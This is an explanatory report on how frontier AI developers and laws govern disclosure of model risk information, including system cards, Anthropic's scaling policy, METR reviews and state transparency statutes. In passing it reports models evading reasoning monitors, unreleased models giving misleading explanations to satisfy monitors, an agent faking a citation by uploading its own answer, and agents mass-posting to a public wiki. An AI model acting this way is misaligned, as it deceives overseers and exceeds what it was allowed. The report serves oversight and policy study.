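# How frontier AI developers decide what risk information to publish and to whom

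## What risk information do frontier AI developers hold, and what choices do they have about releasing it?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, train AI models that are among the most capable available. Before they release a model and while people are using it, they gather evidence about the harm it could do, including whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, how easily users get past its safeguards, and what went wrong in tests. Their risk information consists of this evidence and their own forecasts and reasoning. Nearly all of it exists inside the company first. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of safety practices compiled for the summit Britain hosted that November, describes a "large information asymmetry" between the people who build frontier systems and the people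 who oversee or use them. The law requires developers to share some of this information, and they decide whether to release the rest through company policy and case-by-case judgment.

### From open publication to selective release

AI researchers traditionally put their papers on public servers, often with the code and data, so that others could find mistakes and build on the results. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) describes how companies moved away from this practice. In 2019 OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2 but held back the larger ones for fear of misuse, then released them in stages over nine months while it watched how people used each one. In 2023 it launched GPT-4 with a report that left out the model's size, hardware and training method, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Outsiders find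 it hard to tell these motives apart, because a company may withhold the same information whether it wants to protect the public or its lead over competitors.

By 2026 developers were withholding whole models. Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public because the model was too good at finding dormant software bugs, but it released a version several months later. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not keep reliably enough to what users had authorised, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*.

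As frontier AI developers published less about their methods in technical reports, they began to issue safety documents alongside their major models. By 2023, the UK government was already describing good practice for these documents as emerging.

### Evaluations, thresholds and system cards

Much of the information in those documents comes from dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with or carry out something seriously harmful. Some are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. In others, known as red teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways to make the model misbehave.

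To judge whether a score is alarming, developers set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards or notify someone. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has a threshold called Critical for cyber security. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

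Ideally, several observers with the same evidence would agree on whether a model had crossed such a threshold. The UK government conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for tests alone to settle this, and OpenAI's experience with its Astra model in 2026 supported that view. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in the unreleased model. Its staff had reached that conclusion the night before. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated on 1 September that the model met the threshold, and OpenAI released it two days later. If the company had waited for this firmer finding before announcing anything, the public would have had two days' notice of the release instead of 27.

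The main public document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about the safety of the launch, then covers the training data, the company's internal use of the model and many test results. One result concerns prompt injection, an attack in which hidden instructions in a web page or file are meant to hijack the model. The rate at which the model withstood such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. A developer can also revise a system card after launch. This card's change log shows that within four weeks of publication, OpenAI had corrected a set of health scores that came from a misconfigured test and added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

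### What a developer learns, and when

The earliest risk information a developer can have about a model is a forecast of its capabilities. Before a large training run, the developer can test smaller models and estimate from them what the large one will be able to do. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its next generation of models would bring high cybersecurity risks. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the warning as a hazard, meaning that harm was plausible but had not yet occurred.

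Developers get some capability test results during training, when they pause at checkpoints to measure the model, and more once training ends. Tests run before safeguards are added measure what the model can do, while tests run afterward measure what an ordinary user can get out of it. Without safeguards, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. The Next Web (2026) reported that the version on sale refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a flaw. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that either result alone can mislead. Results after safeguards leave out what someone who stole the model could do, while results before safeguards overstate what most customers can do. Bowen and colleagues examined leading developers' disclosures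 and found that companies rarely evaluated both versions.

The same testing also exposes weaknesses in safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short public summary of the Astra card, reports one that the company found itself. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, and Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's. The model sometimes evaded the monitors in tests that pushed it to do so.

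Staff often start using a model at work well before customers do, and this use reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Employees saw failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on the failures, and later restored limited use under closer monitoring.

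The public record is also thinnest on internal use. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026) that human control was falling dangerously behind the power of the models. Some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Outsiders cannot test these claims, and if they are true, the most alarming evidence concerns models that have no system card. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

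Incidents can happen at any stage. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six from training and testing, which Engadget recounts in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. In one, an agent was asked to name lakes above a certain size and cite a web page as evidence. It found the right lakes but could not supply the citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited the upload.

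Misuse cases mostly come last, because they occur only once people are using the model. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can see what each customer requests and notice when one repeatedly seeks help with malware. OpenAI evidently holds such information about individual accounts, because according to the OpenAI card, Astra can apply stricter limits to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

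### Why outsiders seldom can produce it

Outside researchers are limited more by access than by skill. Nobody outside the company can test a model the company has not shared. After release, outside researchers test the product with its filters on, so they measure the filters and the model together. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is an exception. As a trusted testing partner, it can switch off the developers' cyber filters, and it noted in August 2026 that the general public does not get the models this way. According to a UK government list, outside testers also need the means to retrain a model, related models of other sizes for comparison, and enough time. A developer already has all of these, along with the usage logs.

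The information outsiders can collect on their own is mostly about harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, held more than 2,000 reports in 2024, but Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, point out that it covers only tangible harms from systems already in use. It does not include anticipated risks or near misses.

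Outsiders occasionally find risk information that a developer has not published. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts that the posts were gone by then and that the researchers rebuilt the pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The researchers could rebuild the pages because the agents had written to a public site that kept its history. If the agents had behaved the same way only on OpenAI's own machines, outsiders would have had nothing to find.

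### The five parts of a disclosure decision

A developer that holds a worrying result can split the decision about releasing it into five parts: what to disclose, to whom, when, in how much detail, and under what conditions of use. Wasil and colleagues point out that such decisions are not "all or nothing".

In a hypothetical case, a developer about to release a new model tests it on software that many hospitals use. The model finds and exploits flaws in the software in 6 of 10 trials.

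The developer could disclose that the model has this ability, the flaws themselves, or how well the model's safeguards suppress the behaviour. Someone who needs one of these may have no use for the others. Possible recipients include the software's maker, the hospitals, a government cyber security agency, rival developers whose own models may soon have the same ability, and the public. Kolt and colleagues propose that governments receive everything, including details of how the developer trains its models. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the material on risks and safeguards, and a developer would have to contribute information to receive any.

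The developer could disclose the flaws on the day of the finding, once they have a fix, at release, or in a later periodic report. Wasil and colleagues point out that a developer that stays quiet can still publish later, but no one can take information back once it is out. Delay also has a permanent effect, because a hospital that hears in June what it could have heard in March has lost three months in which to protect itself.

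Developers can choose how much detail to release, from a single sentence ("the model can attack hospital software") to the success rate or full transcripts of the six successful trials. The UK government distinguished summary results, which it thought developers could publish, from detailed techniques for drawing out a dangerous ability, whose publication might itself do harm.

Developers can set conditions on what recipients may do with the information they receive. Cyber security teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, which marks messages by colour. Red means that the recipient may tell nobody else, amber allows sharing with those who need to know, green with closely trusted contacts, and white with anyone. A contract can also limit what the recipient uses the information for. Developers attach conditions to models as well as to findings. The Next Web reported that OpenAI plans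 to give vetted security teams a version of Astra that refuses fewer legitimate defensive requests.

A developer's choices on the five parts produce a range of options, from full publication to silence. Full publication gives everyone the finding and the evidence behind it. A system card is slightly more limited, since it is open to everyone but edited. Under restricted disclosure, selected recipients learn something the public does not. The UK government recommended a graded form of this, with complete information for central authorities, a more limited version for other developers and a general one for the public. The public cannot distinguish restricted disclosure from silence. A reader who finds nothing about hospital software in a system card cannot tell whether the developer briefed a government agency in confidence, told no one, or never ran the test.

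### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes between the three terms in its title, which people who discuss these channels often use interchangeably. Its publisher, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

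| | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing, ahead of any particular event | Between many parties, each giving and receiving | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | One way, usually from company to authority | Awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on the case | Containing the damage and repairing it |

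Sharing depends on trust, and participants stop sharing if they fear that what they say will bring a penalty or help a competitor. Reporting is usually a legal duty, so what gets reported depends on which events the duty covers. After the wiki episode, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. Response is operational work under time pressure, and the Forum warns that requiring companies to send reports does not give the receiving authority any capacity to act.

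The distinction is useful, but the Frontier Model Forum, which drew it, has an interest in where the lines fall because its members are the companies that would have to file the reports. This shows in its treatment of near misses, most of which it would leave to voluntary sharing because, it argues, broad reporting duties bury serious signals under trivial ones. Three years earlier, the UK government wanted developers to report near misses to the authorities along with actual incidents.

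The invented hospital finding falls under sharing, as the Forum defines it, because the model attacked software in a test, nobody was harmed, and no incident occurred that a company would have to report. The Forum's sharing agreement covers such findings as "capabilities of concern", but the agreement is voluntary and so far operates only among member companies, which leaves out both the software's maker and the hospitals.

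## How do developers' own policies settle what is published and what is withheld?

Frontier developers' own disclosure rules stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to be open about how it applied the framework. Companies may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give more detail to trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

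The clause leaves this weighing to each company. Anthropic published its first policy eight months before the Seoul summit and has since written down much of the procedure it follows. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, sets out when the company reports on its risks, who approves the reports, what the company may cut from them and when an outsider must check them.

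### From a test result to a risk report

A finding enters this procedure only if it concerns a risk the policy covers. The policy has thresholds for four risks: helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, helping expert teams make new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on in sensitive settings, and the automation of research, especially AI research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it would not require Anthropic to include the invented finding about hospital software in a risk report. The company could add the finding voluntarily or put it in the system card.

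Suppose instead that Anthropic tests a model that only its own staff use, and the model completes a month-long AI research project alone. Anthropic's risk reports cover every model the public can use, but they cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that its risks from sabotage or automated research could significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, Anthropic must include any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A single test project is not such a deployment, so Anthropic has to decide whether the model's risks could be significantly greater than those it has already reported.

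If the answer is yes, Anthropic has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis of the model. The policy sets no deadline for making the determination once the test result is in, so a team could spend two months debating what the result means without violating the policy.

If the answer is no, the finding has no deadline of its own. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A finding about a released model made just after that date can therefore go unpublished for about seven months. It will often come out sooner, because new models have system cards and Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The August 2026 report described the company's models as of 15 July. The blogger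 Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "like quite a while".

Anthropic's risk reports go further than system cards, which mainly record tests. In them, Anthropic has to explain how a harm could occur, what evidence it has, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and why it believes the benefits justify that risk. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on its coverage of unreleased models, apparently including one it calls only "Model 2". It also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of the company's sabotage assessment.

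### Who drafts, approves and cuts

Anthropic's specialists assess the risk and draft the report. They ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders too, for criticism. The colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead.

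Anthropic's management approves the report before sending it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to represent the public interest in how the company is run. The board and the trust do not normally have to approve management's decision, but they must when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

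Anthropic lists four reasons for cutting material from the public version: legal or contractual obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Public safety and intellectual property correspond to the two Seoul exceptions. The reasons "include but are not limited to" these four, and the policy does not specify who decides what to cut. It also does not make cuts depend on the Seoul test of whether the harm from publishing outweighs the benefit to society. Only an external reviewer, if there is one, is asked to consider that question.

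Readers of the public version can at least see where material has been redacted. Since July 2026 Anthropic has had to disclose every redaction, as it had already done in its previous report. It also aims to give a reason for each, but warns that the reason will often be "very high-level". A reader told that a paragraph was removed to protect intellectual property still cannot tell whether it would have changed the conclusion.

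Until July, all Anthropic staff with ordinary clearance received the full text. Now at least 200 employees do, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic made the change because some information may be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. Employees with the full text can tell what the public version omits, and Anthropic relies on them to object if it omits too much.

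Employees can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. If a breach is confirmed and poses a material safety risk, the company will tell its board and "may" tell the public. It has sometimes done so, as in October 2024, when it disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

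### When an outsider must review the report

Anthropic has committed to an external review of a risk report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

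Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review of all or part of any risk report, whether or not the two conditions hold. The review may be public or private, so outsiders may not see the result. The trust must also approve the reviewers. They need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff, and they should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for their income.

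In a full review, Anthropic gives the reviewers nearly everything. It may withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to preserve its legal rights, and it states that sensitivity alone is not a sufficient reason. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive has already approved the report, so the reviewers cannot delay the decision, though their comments can embarrass the company. Anthropic "will try to work toward" completing reviews before the board and the trust receive the report.

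The reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size. They must also assess whether the stated reasons for the redactions are sound, whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage is relevant to a point where the reviewers disagree with the report.

Anthropic's choice of verbs separates its firm promises from its intentions:

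| Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| "will" | Publishing a risk report every three to six months; disclosing that each redaction exists; arranging a review when both conditions hold or the trust asks |
| "aim to" or "work toward" | Keeping redactions few; giving a brief reason for each; making comprehensive public review a regular practice |
| "may" | Redacting for reasons beyond the four listed; including extra models; telling the public about a serious breach of the policy |

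Even Anthropic's firm promise of a review depends on its own judgment that a model has crossed the threshold. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI advances as much in one year as it otherwise would in two, for reasons plausibly related to automated research.

Anthropic revised this definition twice in 2026. In April it specified that it meant the speed of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it excluded a case that readers had raised, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace level. The company argued that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, and it admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". Both changes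 may be sensible, but they mean that the company has twice changed the threshold at which it must involve outsiders.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks, read a private version of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. Unlike Anthropic, it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

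Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold for faster AI progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the prospectus, Anthropic had stated in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

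The review rule applies when a risk report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold, but the threshold depends partly on how fast the whole field or company is moving. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met its threshold without having a "highly capable" model, and could then publish a heavily redacted report with no compulsory review. If the November determination counts under the rule, any significant redactions in the next report, due by February 2027, will require a reviewer.

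Anthropic has invited reviewers even when the rule did not require it to. According to Zvi, the trust had not requested a review of the August report when it came out, and he thought it should do so next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of a wider study it had arranged with the company. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

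According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. METR is in the highest, and six of its staff have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, though not to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Since the policy lets formal reviewers publish freely apart from confidential material, a review on SecureBio's terms would not appear to qualify as a formal review.

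### What Anthropic has cut so far

The policy gives Anthropic wide latitude over redactions, and most of what outsiders know about how the company has used that latitude comes from METR's reviews. In October 2025, METR compared the full and public versions of a pilot risk report on sabotage and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that none of the four companies removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions METR marked in the text.

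A review can also change what the developer publishes. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. When METR published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to update the public version of the report along the lines the two had discussed.

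The largest known redactions came in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit, published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

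METR could report all this because its agreement with Anthropic gave it the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Without that right, readers would have seen the conclusions with no sign of how much evidence was missing. Developers and reviewers negotiate these terms. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic had since become more open in the talks.

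### Promises to governments and other companies

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic safety standard. Anthropic's models have since passed that threshold. Version 3.4 no longer includes the promise or a similar one for a higher threshold, and its changelog does not mention the removal.

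Anthropic's remaining commitment is narrower. If a model could help expert teams develop new chemical or biological weapons, the company will identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, write recommendations for early detection and response, and share these with policymakers. That would give officials advice about a type of threat, but it does not oblige the company to tell them that a particular model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewritten policy, introduced in February, as a way to increase transparency and accountability. The rewrite added regular public risk reports but removed a promised notice to the government, although the law now requires some reporting to authorities regardless of company policy.

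The frameworks that other developers published in 2025 divide their commitments among audiences differently. OpenAI's firmest commitments in its Preparedness Framework (April 2025) are to the public. For major releases, OpenAI "will" publish the scope of its tests, the results for each risk category it tracks and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact or summarise these to protect intellectual property or safety. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. After its agents' posts on a German wiki came to light in September 2026, OpenAI also said it would set rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour.

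Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is more specific about governments. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims to" share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. This could include test results and plans for safeguards, subject to confidentiality. The company "may also consider" telling other organisations, and none of these frameworks comes closer to promising to warn rivals. The companies mostly leave such warnings to voluntary arrangements like the Frontier Model Forum's.

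Meta's framework of February 2025 uses risk thresholds to decide whether to keep developing a model or release it, and says less about whom Meta would tell. Meta plans to keep sharing information about its evaluations through model documentation and research papers. xAI's framework of August 2025 is the most permissive of the five, and would let the company publish nothing without breaking a promise. Under it, xAI "may" publish test results and other information, redact them for public safety, national security or intellectual property, and give unredacted versions to government agencies or outside testers.

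### How much should companies be free to decide?

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the November redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that cutting so much made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would risk giving other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was studying.

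Fixed rules also have a drawback when the science is changing quickly. Anthropic maintains that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and a company that promises too much in advance may later quietly ignore the promise. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, accepted this argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On balance, it preferred a company that was honest about its constraints to one that retained commitments it would not follow. It also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that risk reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

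In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra objects to the dependence on company judgment. She argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers report results on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has just taught the models to pass those tests. In a mature field, an auditor could check a company's claim against an accepted standard, but no such standards exist here yet, and Cotra argues that researchers cannot develop them if they have to rely on "opaque judgment".

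McCandlish's argument is strongest for technical methods that a competitor could copy. It is weaker for the size of the speed-up or the reasoning that leads from the evidence to a conclusion about risk, and METR was able to publish its headline findings. But the two kinds of information overlap. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. A trusted reviewer's verdict might be enough if the evidence were clear, but when experts who have seen it remain unsure, other researchers have more reason to want to see it themselves.

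Another objection is that these promises may not last. Anthropic can change its policy with its board's approval, after consulting the trust, as long as it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. For this reason Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and concluded that it rests on trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recommends making some of these practices compulsory through legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded inside the companies.

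## What does the law make developers tell the public, and what only the authorities?

Legislators had turned some of these practices into law before Amodei called for more. California was the first US state to act, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a different bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", but she had already agreed with legislators to amend it, and the amended act follows California's closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with the Illinois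 General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315.

Under all three laws, the public gets a general account of how a company manages severe risks and a short report on each new model. A state agency confidentially receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally. The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator much more of the evidence and the public a weaker right to see it. The US federal government relies on voluntary testing agreements, although securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about some risks.

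### Which companies and dangers the state laws cover

The state laws apply to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most disclosure duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but companies sell the same models across the country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

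All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

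The invented hospital finding would meet this definition of catastrophic risk if the model could break into hospitals by itself and disrupt treatment badly enough to kill more than 50 patients. If a human attacker had to direct the model throughout, the same number of deaths would probably not count, because the cyberattack clause covers only models that act without meaningful oversight. Harm that builds up over many smaller incidents does not count either.

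| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Public | Risk framework; report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted yearly audit | Summary of training data; summaries of framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce risk |
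| Authority only | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same | Full framework and model report; incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Same | Same | In public summaries: details that would weaken safeguards, sensitive commercial information |
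| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

### What developers must publish

Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The state laws list ten subjects for it to cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company chooses its own thresholds and tests. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so a change can be in effect for a month before outsiders learn of it.

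The company must also obey its framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since firm ones become legal duties. It also matters which document counts as the framework. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's requirements and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no threshold. California would probably find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the voluntary policy.

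Developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer's report only has to list the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains these items satisfies the requirement. Illinois also requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format, to make a company's claims easier to check.

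The developer can publish this report when it releases the model, so it doesn't have to give anyone advance notice. The report can contain little detail, because none of the three laws specifies which tests to run or requires scores. They also don't require results from both before and after safeguards are applied, which Bowen and colleagues recommend reporting.

Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they manage it. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It could apply to a system card that described a dangerous model as harmless, but it does not require a company to disclose a worrying result that the required summaries leave out.

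### What only the authorities learn

Developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The term covers four kinds of event:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- theft of model weights or tampering with them, if it causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

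If a thief copied a developer's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws until it led to injury. By then the thief could have been running the model without safeguards for months. A test result does not count as an incident either, so the developer in the hospital example would not have to file an incident report with the state. The narrow definition also supports Tyler Johnston's view that the laws would not cover episodes like the posts on the German wiki. Those posts injured nobody, so they would qualify only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to escape its controls and had thereby demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

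California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait to finish its own investigation. In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The first report needs only the date, a plain description and an explanation of why the event qualifies as an incident, and the developer can amend it later.

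The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law because they might contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". New York and Illinois exempt them too. Officials may forward a report to other government bodies. The public gets an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, due from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. So few companies train models on this scale that officials may struggle to describe an incident usefully without identifying the developer. None of the laws requires anyone to warn rival developers, or the hospitals whose software a model can attack.

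The authorities may also hear from employees. California and Illinois protect staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. These provisions do not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern, and share the reports with their directors each quarter. New York's amended act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no equivalent section. However, the new office that enforces it, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can consider adding reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

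### Models that stay inside the company

Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model. The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, so a model that only employees use needs no report, however capable it is. Giving outside testers access to a model does not count as deployment.

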